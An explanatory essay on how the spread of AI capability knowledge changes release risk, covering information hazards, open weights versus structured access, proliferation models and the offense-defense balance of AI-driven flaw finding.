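# How the spread of knowledge across many actors changes the risk of releasing information about AI capabilities

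## What is released, and what changes when it spreads

Information about AI capabilities is knowledge of what artificial intelligence systems can do, and of how to build or use systems that do it. Companies, universities and governments constantly release it as announcements, test results, research papers, program code and the AI models themselves. Most of it harms nobody. Some of it is dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm, and whoever releases it has to guess who will acquire it. Wider spread can raise or lower the risk. A technique for breaking into computers may be safe when ten careful people know it and dangerous when a million do, or it may be safer with the million if most of them use it to repair their own machines. "Scalability of knowledge" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term, for how the effects of a piece of knowledge change as more people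 have it and find more uses for it.

The usual term for the harmful side is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom did not weigh these harms against the benefits of knowledge, so calling a result an information hazard leaves open whether anyone should withhold it.

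### One capability in seven forms

Some software flaws let an outsider crash or take over the machine that runs the software. Whoever finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to attack, so skill at finding flaws is dual-use. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April by the American AI company Anthropic, claims that only the best human specialists surpass the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at this skill. It reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The totals are Anthropic's own count, though the company says that OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched that flaw.

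The least Anthropic could have released was the news that a model can do this. Once published, that news is available to anyone and cannot be retracted. It contains no method, but it can still help others. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for cases where a general idea creates risk when it spreads, even without a detailed specification. He observed that merely showing something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will repeat it.

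Demonstrating that a capability is achievable can prompt other laboratories to pursue it, even if they learn no technique, because it raises their estimate of the chance of success. In an invented example, a laboratory could spend $50 million trying to build a flaw-finding model that would be worth $200 million to it, so the attempt breaks even at a 25 percent chance of success. While its managers put the chance at 10 percent, the expected return is $20 million and they leave the project alone. Then a rival demonstrates a working model. The managers raise their estimate to 60 percent, the expected return becomes $120 million, and they start.

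Demonstrating a capability often also reveals which line of research could produce it. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and a competitor who believes this can work on ordinary programming ability and expect hacking ability to follow. Such hints most help people who already have the money and staff to act on them. Withholding information also carries a risk, because, as Bostrom warned, an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable.

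A benchmark score measures how well a model performs on a fixed set of tasks. Other developers can use it to see how far behind they are, and customers and criminals can use it to choose a model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) named GLM-5.2 as the most capable freely downloadable model for cyberattacks at the time of testing. It also estimated that one long run of a simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model.

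Both models were already public, but the comparison saves an attacker the work of searching. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, in which pointing to especially potent ideas or data raises the risk even when they are already known. The comparison saves a bank's security team the same work, so the hazard alone is not enough to decide whether to publish. Nobody can withdraw a published score, but it becomes outdated. The technology news site The Decoder soon reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that a newer Chinese model had overtaken GLM-5.2.

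A paper also reveals the method. Anthropic published technical details for some of the flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a text. The hash does not reveal the text but lets the company prove later what it had written. Anthropic explained on its security research blog that over 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The details of those unpatched flaws are a clear case of what Bostrom called a data hazard, in which the specific data create the risk, because an attacker who obtained them would not need Mythos Preview.

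Readers of a paper still have to turn it into something that works. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that a strong scientific insight matters most to very capable people who could not quite have reached it alone, whereas code matters most to the less capable, because experts can often reconstruct it from the paper. Ready-made attack code lets people with very little expertise exploit some software flaws. Journals can retract papers and hosting sites can delete code, but readers keep what they have learned and any copies they have saved.

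Leaving out the dangerous part of the code is a limited remedy. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes how Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could do nothing with the chatbot unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane argues more generally that no level of detail in "how to" knowledge gives a recipient enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

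Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Such models are often called "open source", though that term traditionally also requires the code and data to be public. People who download the weights avoid the most expensive step, which is training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million processor-hours. The resulting file is about 61 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single high-end processor.

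Anthropic has not released the weights of Mythos Preview, but the weights of models with weaker cyber skills do circulate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Kimi K3 with the British institute shortly before the model's weights were scheduled for release in July 2026, and found it far below the most recent leading models on cyber tasks.

Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible release. In the model card for its open-weight models, OpenAI stated that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 contributing experts, notes that hosting platforms can still delist a model, which hinders casual misusers,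 but that motivated ones will find a copy somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. Licences restrain only those who respect them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

A finished tool is a program that anyone can operate, such as a scanner that lists a website's weaknesses. It requires less skill than any other form of release, so it gives the capability to the least skilled attackers and to small firms with no security staff. If the tool runs on the maker's server, the maker can withdraw it by switching the server off, but copies on users' own computers are as permanent as downloaded weights.

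That second arrangement is the basis of structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service without receiving its weights. Shevlane described an AI model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and structured access as a way to offer the tool while keeping the file. The provider controls use by vetting customers, monitoring requests or blocking some of them. It also has to prevent customers from modifying or reproducing the model, since the other controls would not apply to a modified copy.

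Anthropic chose this form for Mythos Preview. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. On 6 October 2026 it opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Anthropic can end any of this access, at least in principle, but it cannot recall what customers have already learned. A list of flaws that a partner produced last month can spread like any other data. Offering a model as a service also does not protect its weights from theft, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

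### What changes as holders multiply

As a piece of knowledge spreads to more people, the people who hold it become more varied. A company can choose the first fifty recipients but has little control over the next fifty thousand, because anyone who has the information can easily pass it on. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argued that the hazard therefore depends partly on who has the information, not only on the information itself. Only a state, or something like one, can make practical use of complete knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas a single person can exploit a flaw in banking software.

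They also concluded that the risk of publicising an easily discovered result depends on who is likely to misuse it. If the likely wrongdoers are few and sophisticated, they probably know it already, so sharing it widely may be safe. Publicising it can be risky when the likely wrongdoers are many and unskilled, because many of them would never have discovered it alone. A larger population also contains more people who may cause harm without malice, because they are careless or under commercial pressure to cut corners.

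A release becomes harder to recall with every copy. A supplier can ask fifty organisations under contract to delete a file and check that they have done so, but it cannot reach everyone who downloaded a public file. The ability to recall a model matters because developers often cannot foresee the effects of releasing it. Shevlane attributed this partly to things that change afterwards, such as which complementary technologies exist and how many people are inclined to misuse the model. An open-weight model that was harmless when released may become dangerous two years later when somebody combines it with a better tool, and by then the developer cannot withdraw it. Because open-weight models spread across borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts their misuse as a shared international interest. It also calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation,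 since prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public.

Holders also build on what they receive, so the version that spreads is seldom the one its maker tested. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, in mid-2025. Much of this work is useful, such as adapting models to draft legal documents or to handle minority languages that no large company serves. Other developers remove the safeguards on purpose, and some weaken them by accident. Further training can weaken safeguards even when the material is harmless, and standard tests often miss the change. Bengio and colleagues add that anyone who builds on an open-weight model inherits its flaws, and that the original developer cannot make them install a correction.

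The same process applies to papers. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that a publication without code or practical tools often prompts further work that makes the research easier to use. A cautious release may therefore lead others to build the finished tool that the original researchers declined to provide. It is hard to say how responsible those researchers are for what follows, because each later contributor adds a step.

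Spread also increases the number of defenders. More people can look for weaknesses, test remedies and warn others. Some of that work requires the weights. AISI, for example, has a team whose safety research depends partly on them. But more defenders help only if they can do something effective. Shevlane and Dafoe would ask how many more people will work on a solution after disclosure, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to put into use. Software flaws are relatively easy to defend against, because a patch can remove a flaw completely and reach most users over the internet. Faked voices on the telephone are harder to defend against, because they exploit people's habit of recognising each other by voice. The offence-defence balance of a piece of knowledge is how much it helps attackers compared with defenders.

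Even in software, the number of defenders can be misleading. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. There were too few people to write, check and install repairs, so ten thousand more people who could find flaws would have lengthened the queue before they shortened it. Some of them might also have tired of waiting and published flaws that had not yet been repaired.

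Suppose a thousand people have a flaw-finding model and one more person obtains it. If she maintains a widely used program that nobody else has examined, her copy protects everyone who runs the program. If she is an extortionist and the thousand already include every competent maintainer, her copy adds only danger. If she is an extortionist who could already have bought the same service elsewhere, her copy may add almost nothing. The model and the number of holders are the same in all three cases, so the question is when another holder adds risk and when they add protection.

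## Models of who receives the knowledge and what they can do with it

### Identical holders

The simplest model assumes that each of N people with a piece of knowledge has the same probability p of causing a disaster with it, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them causes a disaster is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With an invented p of one in a million, the chance of disaster rises from 0.001 percent with 10 holders to 9.5 percent with 100,000 and 63 percent with a million, solely because more people have the knowledge.

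In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) used this model to estimate how long a civilisation would survive once many people could end it. His p is a probability per year, so the risk grows with time as well as with the number of people. In a later essay, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he supposed that 3,000 molecular biologists knew how to bring civilisation down and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. Civilisation would then have an even chance of lasting 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, the figure drops to 23 years.

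Sotos also calculated that adding a 3,001st biologist with the knowledge shortens civilisation's median lifespan by 28 days, while adding a 30,001st shortens it by less than seven hours. The effect shrinks only because the disaster can happen just once and will probably come soon anyway. It does not shrink for harms that can repeat. If every holder commits fraud at the same rate, the 30,001st steals as much as the first. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) predicts that the spread of AI will cause harm mostly in this cumulative way, and compares it to climate change, where many people pursuing their own interests gradually add to a common danger.

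Nobody has a good estimate of p, since no database lists people's intentions. To estimate N, Sotos counted people who had written five or more papers that PubMed indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. He found at most about 180,000, which he took as a rough guide to how many people might be able to exploit some future technique.

Records of past plots suggest that even people who intend harm seldom cause it on a large scale. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives figures from a database of chemical and biological plots. Of 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 214 led to use and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to use and none caused 100 casualties. These people had already decided to attack, so p for an ordinary holder should be far lower. But the figures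 reflect the knowledge and tools the plotters had, and a dangerous release would change both.

It is often unclear whether the knowledge is dangerous at all. Suppose that p is the same for everyone but is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, so that its average is still one in a million. A million holders then create no risk if p is zero and an 86 percent chance of disaster if p is two in a million. The average is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent in the original model. With ten million holders, disaster is nearly certain in the original model, but here its chance cannot exceed 50 percent however many people have the knowledge.

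If disasters can repeat, a million holders cause one on average in both models, so the lower figure is less reassuring than it looks. In the model with shared uncertainty, they cause none if the knowledge is harmless and two on average if it is dangerous. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it.

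Shared uncertainty also affects what a publisher can learn from a limited release. If half a million people receive the knowledge and nothing goes wrong, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50 to 27 percent, but a release of that size has a 32 percent chance of causing a disaster. A release to a thousand people is much safer, but if nothing went wrong, the probability would fall only to 49.95 percent, because so small a release would probably pass without incident even if the knowledge were dangerous.

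For a given average chance of causing a disaster, differences between holders raise the total risk, while uncertainty about a chance they all share lowers it. If half of the million holders would never cause a disaster and the other half each have a two-in-a-million chance of causing one, the total risk goes back up to 63 percent. If 999,999 are harmless and one is certain to act, the average is still one in a million, but disaster is certain. Sotos remarked that variation in p, each holder's chance of causing a disaster, makes survival less likely for a given average, which is true of differences between holders but not of shared uncertainty.

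A single holder of the knowledge can also decide the outcome without meaning any harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes several research groups that could each take a dangerous step. Even if just one believes that the benefits outweigh the risks, it can go ahead and decide for everyone.

The model also assumes that holders act independently, but one attack can make a second more or less likely. Attackers copy methods that have worked for others. An attack also alerts defenders, who may then block the method.

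### Recipients with different abilities

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of ability in which people gain most from a publication. People in this zone can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves.

One way to quantify this is to multiply the probability that a recipient can apply the knowledge by the probability that they would not otherwise have had it. The figures in this table are invented.

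| Group | Members | Can apply it | Would not have had it anyway | Newly capable holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programmes | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Skilled groups | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 450 |
| Novices | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |

A skilled group has a 45 percent chance of gaining the capability from the release, compared with 9 percent for a state programme and 1 percent for a novice, so skilled groups are in the Goldilocks zone. But there are a thousand novices for every skilled group, so novices make up about 96 percent of those who gain the capability. This result depends heavily on the guess that 1 percent of novices can apply the knowledge. If the true share were below 0.045 percent, more skilled groups than novices would gain the capability. Researchers therefore run experiments to measure how much novices can do with help.

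The last column counts the people who could now attack, which is far more than the number who will. Suppose one in 50 of the skilled groups is a criminal gang that would use the capability, while only one in 100,000 novices would. The release then produces nine attackers among the skilled groups and, on average, 0.1 among the novices. The damage that a skilled group and a novice could each do may differ just as widely.

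Which actors fall in the zone depends on the form of the release. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so even very capable organisations gain from publication. If no state programme in the table would have found the knowledge on its own, the number of newly capable programmes rises from 0.9 to 9. The "script kiddie" case, named after slang for unskilled hackers who run other people's programs, is at the other extreme. A tool that half of the novices could operate would give the capability to 500,000 of them.

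The same arithmetic supports Lewis and colleagues' warning about publicising even easily discovered results when the likely wrongdoers are many and unskilled. A publisher who considers only the most capable adversary will underestimate how much the release adds to the risk. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar complaint about discussions of AI-written disinformation, where people are tempted to consider only states that could build the technology themselves and forget actors with less talent and computing power.

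Many dangerous projects also require several pieces of information. Lewis and colleagues argue that a single piece is less hazardous when more of the others remain unknown. For example, if a project needs six pieces and a novice has a one-in-ten chance of working out each one alone, then on average one of a million novices would complete the set. Publishing one piece raises that number to ten. Once five are public, 100,000 novices can complete the set, and publishing the sixth lets all one million do so. The first publication adds nine capable people and the last adds 900,000, although the two papers may look equally harmless when read alone.

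Real pieces vary in difficulty, and Lewis and colleagues consider the hardest one the most hazardous. It may be a broadly useful technique or tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. They also warn about information that can replace another scarce resource. For example, a method that works with cheap equipment helps people whose main obstacle was money.

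*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares biological threats from many poorly resourced actors with threats from a few powerful ones. In its model, an actor must succeed at every step in a chain to carry out an attack, and power is very unequally distributed. If an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

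Suppose the six-piece example also includes ten state programmes, each with a 90 percent chance of working out any given piece. With all six pieces secret, about five programmes and one novice would be expected to complete the project. Once two pieces are public, about seven programmes and 100 novices would be expected to do so. A series of publications can therefore change who is most likely to attack, as well as how many people could.

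Sources disagree about whether many of those people would want to attack. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mainly to technological limits and claims that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that AI does not yet give a would-be attacker much more reason to choose a pathogen over other weapons, because it also makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier.

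Both explanations fit a past with few attacks, but they imply different things about a release that reaches novices. If technology has been the main obstacle, removing that obstacle could lead to many attacks. If most potential attackers prefer other weapons, the number of capable people could grow much faster than the number of attacks. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who criticise AI companies for concentrating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglecting states and terrorist groups. The companies may be focusing on the largest group in the table while the most damaging attackers are in a smaller one.

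### What defenders can do with the knowledge

Sotos's model includes defence only indirectly, since a good defence reduces the number of people who can cause the disaster. Shevlane and Dafoe examine how a release might lead to such a defence. A release helps defenders only if they lacked the knowledge. A software company, for example, gains from learning about a hidden flaw but not from learning about a form of misuse that everybody can foresee.

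Defenders then need a remedy. A superficial change is sometimes enough, but the weakness may lie in the basic design. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks overwhelm any defence. The remedy also has to reach the people at risk. A company can change its own website immediately, but other remedies may require millions of people to replace a device or change a habit.

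Most of these points favour defenders when the information is about a software flaw, because patches work well and programmers can often write one within weeks. Attackers also have a reasonable chance of finding a flaw on their own, so publishing it helps them less than publishing a rare scientific discovery would. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore see a reasonable case for publishing flaws once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

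Mechanical locks are an example of a technology whose weaknesses can be expensive to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing weaknesses was normal in computer security.

Information about a dangerous virus can help researchers develop a vaccine or treatment, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote in 2020. If nobody can turn the information into protection, publishing it mainly helps people who want to make the virus.

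Even a partial remedy for AI that imitates people can have serious drawbacks. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Detecting synthetic voices might require monitoring calls and using a great deal of computing power, and a detection system might wrongly flag genuine conversations. Warning the public also has a drawback, because people who learn to distrust what they hear and read may stop believing true information.

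Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, partly to help others detect such text. When they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as one reason not to make a detector freely available. They also noted that publication may help attackers more than it helps large platforms such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and would probably discover useful insights on their own.

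Shevlane and Dafoe concluded tentatively that publication would harm security more than it helped in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress. Much of their argument concerned synthetic text and speech, the main worries at the time. Finding software flaws is also an AI capability, but defenders can patch the flaws, so it shares many of the advantages that Shevlane and Dafoe attributed to computer security.

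### When both sides search harder

If everyone gets access to a model that finds flaws, attackers and defenders both find more of them. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. They treat better search tools as more investment, because each side can find more with the same effort.

Their cyberattack model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. Since the two sides search independently, the defender misses, on average, a fraction (N − D)/N of the attacker's discoveries, which leaves the attacker with A × (N − D)/N usable flaws.

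Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker has 100p(1 − p) flaws that the defender has missed, which is 9 when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5 and 9 again when p is 0.9. When both sides find little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws the defender has missed. When both find nearly everything, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker discovers.

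Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and also found it in a model of ground invasions. Larger armies first help the attacker break through thinly held parts of a border, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line.

They list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can hold it.
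- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but achieves something if it succeeds at even one point.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 20 percent chance of missing. On average, 2 out of 10 missiles get through, or 200 out of 1,000. The ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect the attacker to keep gaining as both sides fire more.

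They suggested future study of pathogens and of phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into revealing information or granting access. The software result may not apply to either. In phishing, for example, an attacker can invent a new story for every telephone call, so there may be no fixed stock of weak points to exhaust.

### Testing the turn to defence

The prediction that defenders eventually benefit depends on them fixing the flaws they find. If a system has 100 flaws and defenders fix only 30 percent of those they find, the attacker has 100p(1 − 0.3p) usable flaws. The next table compares this case with the one where defenders fix every flaw they find.

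| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find | Attacker's usable flaws if defenders fix 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 42.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 65.7 |

If repairs are slow, better searching by both sides never comes to favour defenders. In this example, the attacker's total eventually falls only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. If they fix 80 percent, the total peaks at about 31 and then falls to 20 once both sides find every flaw. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws it had found. If that rate were permanent, better searching by both sides would help attackers almost without limit. But the figure came from an early stage, and repairs take time.

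Better tools for finding flaws can also slow repairs. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes language models that produce plausible but false security reports in seconds, which experts then spend hours or days reviewing. Attackers might also hide new flaws in patches they submit to overworked maintainers. According to research it cites, such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defences detected only around 62 percent of attempts. A company that releases a flaw-finding model may therefore help defenders more by also paying people to review reports and patches.

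Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that no new flaws appear while both sides are searching, but programmers keep adding code, and new mistakes with it. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as a queue that new ones join while defenders work through the old ones. In one example, AI quadruples both the rate at which flaws arrive and the rate of attack while defenders' resources stay the same, and the expected number of openings rises substantially. The inputs are illustrative, so the result is not a forecast, but it shows that finding most existing flaws is not enough if defenders cannot keep up with new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run prediction also depends on defenders keeping up.

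The basic model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. This is pessimistic for defenders, because people who use the same AI model may find many of the same flaws. If both sides found exactly the same flaws and defenders fixed them all first, attackers would have none left to use. The overlap helps defenders less when repairs are slow. If both sides find the same 50 flaws and defenders fix 30 percent, attackers can still use 35, compared with 42.5 when the two sides search independently.

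The attackers and defenders in the table are also equally good at searching. If attackers find half of the flaws and defenders find 90 percent, attackers are left with 5 flaws to exploit. If the figures are reversed, they are left with 45. A release that reaches both groups on the same day may still produce such a gap, because some organisations take much longer to adopt new tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the scaling result assumes companies will invest in defence. If a small firm never searches for flaws, attackers can exploit every one they find, however good the tools have become.

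The number of usable flaws may also be the wrong measure of safety. If any single flaw is enough to break in, an attacker with an average of nine is almost certain to succeed, so the fall from 25 to 9 makes little difference. In the basic model, even when both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. At 99.9 percent, the chance is about 10 percent. Defenders may therefore have to wait much longer for protection than they would expect from the average number of usable flaws.

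*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) summarises several arguments that AI currently favours attackers, including that an attacker needs only one working attack while defenders must stop them all. Attackers can also tolerate many failed attempts, whereas a hospital has to keep its systems running while it repairs them. The study tested AI agents in live contests where they had to attack other systems and defend their own. When a defence counted as successful only if the service stayed available, the agents' success rates at defending and at gaining initial access showed no statistically significant difference.

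The paper interprets this as near-parity, at least in such contests. The finding is evidence against the idea that attackers must always win. But finding no significant difference does not prove that the two sides were equal, and a contestant can repair its own system without waiting for a supplier or interrupting patient care.

These calculations all model increases in an existing capability. In a companion article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish such quantitative changes from qualitative ones, which introduce a new way of fighting. They acknowledge that AI's greatest effect might come from a new method, which is harder to predict because both sides have to learn how to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI has so far mainly made existing cyberattack methods faster or larger in scale.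 The scaling model is therefore relevant, but the report still considers it uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

An essay from the blog The Course Correct, republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a technology has no single offence-defence balance, because the balance depends on who is attacking whom and what they want. In one of its examples, a country builds strong border walls against a neighbour's army. Another neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them, because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that danger, so a defence against the first neighbour makes a biological attack by the second more attractive.

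The same objection applies to averages over everyone who receives a flaw-finding model. A bank with a large security team may become safer from extortionists, while a hospital that rarely updates its software becomes an easier target for them. We can infer little from either result about a conflict between two governments that could both have built the model themselves.

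## Arguments about knowledge that others already hold or will release

A release may change little if attackers already have the knowledge or would soon get it elsewhere, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Publishers often defend risky releases this way, and they are sometimes right, since a gang that already has a good flaw-finding model gains little from a second one. But the claim that attackers "will get it anyway" can rest on a prediction about what the attackers will do or about what other researchers will do, and researchers can decide together not to release the knowledge.

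### How attackers could get the knowledge anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe list three routes. Attackers might discover the knowledge themselves, get it from other attackers, or read it in somebody else's publication.

Whether attackers can discover the information themselves depends on their skill and resources and on what the publisher plans to release. Experts can often rebuild code from a paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that very few people outside AI research could have had the original insight. The argument that attackers could build it themselves is therefore stronger for releasing the code behind a published paper than for publishing the paper.

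In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was futile. They showed that skilled people could reproduce the model after OpenAI had announced and described it, but not that anyone would have thought of it without OpenAI or that less skilled people could have copied it. By publishing their version, they also gave it to people who could not have built one.

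Independent discovery matters more when attackers share what they find. In an invented example, 200 criminal gangs could use a new method of attack, and each has a 1 percent chance of discovering it this year. If the gangs keep their discoveries to themselves, about two will have the method by the end of the year, and publication would give it to the other 198. If any gang that finds the method sells it to all the rest, there is an 87 percent chance that every gang will have it without publication. Publication would then give the method to only about 27 more gangs on average.

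Defenders may also find a method without being told about it, so a publisher who assumes that only attackers will find it on their own should have a reason.

### A rule for the whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a publication is less worrying if attackers would discover the information themselves or share it with each other. They reject two other reasons for worrying less, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing and that the paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make.

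Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous result. Each expects the others to publish, concludes that its own paper will make no difference, and publishes. Together they cause a release that perhaps none of them wanted and that they could have prevented by agreeing to wait. Such an agreement would not have stopped a criminal gang from making the same discovery, so it is reasonable to take the gang's behaviour as given but to treat publication by the laboratories as something they can decide together.

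The weakness of this approach is that the field may never agree on a rule, or may agree and then break it. A laboratory that follows the rule without an agreement helps only if most of the others also withhold the result. In a hypothetical field of ten laboratories, if each of the other nine has a 5 percent chance of publishing this year, a laboratory that withholds the result has a 63 percent chance of keeping it from the public for the year. If each has a 30 percent chance, this falls to 4 percent, and the laboratory gives up credit for the discovery while protecting almost nobody.

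Some publishers also will not follow any rule the field sets. If a company in another country has set a date for releasing an equivalent model, and nobody can persuade it to wait, other developers have to plan for that release much as they would for a discovery by attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe do not make this exception, but it seems consistent with their question, because a field can set rules only for people who might follow them. The exception is easy to abuse, though, because a developer who wants to publish has an incentive to conclude that its rivals cannot be persuaded to wait.

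Even if someone else will publish the same information, that is a poor reason to publish it first. If the information will certainly appear next week, releasing it today does little harm or good, and mostly benefits the publisher through credit or sales. If the other publication is six months away, waiting may give a software company time to prepare a patch, but it may also leave defenders unaware of a danger for those six months. The argument therefore depends partly on how far capable open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

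A rule also has to specify how much research to judge together. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge the family of methods that a paper will lead to, because the weaknesses of a first version may soon disappear. One argument for publishing GPT-2 was that its text was too hard to control for use in a disinformation campaign. Later models such as Grover began to fix this by letting users specify details like an article's title.

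### Measuring what a release adds

Many developers now ask a question that Shevlane and Dafoe would partly exclude: how much does this release add to what is already available? The answer is the release's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing technology and information already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it in open-weight models:

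1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how they would do it and what resources they have.
2. Find out how much risk of this kind exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the existing risk or get past the existing defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk, including by using the models themselves.
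6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

These steps can change the conclusion even when nobody disputes what a model can do. For example, a model may write excellent scam emails, but a filter may block them as well as it blocks scam emails written by people. An open-weight model may describe dangerous pathogens accurately, but so do public websites.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. Four of them, on scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence on the fourth step. The finding means that the studies could not show by themselves that open-weight models had increased the risk to society, not that the models were safe or the studies were wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also thought the studies' conclusions differed partly because the studies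 had examined different steps.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. The first was finding software flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models, attackers already had good tools for the task, and defenders could use the new models too.

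The second was making sexual images of real people without their consent. This problem was also old. People had long used Photoshop for it, and users of one bot on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 such images of women. But people can retrain an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the retrained model, others need little skill to use it. Some of these models run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk, clear cases of harm, and few good defences. They considered it too late to stop the spread of the general models, but thought authorities and websites could still act against the retrained models and the images.

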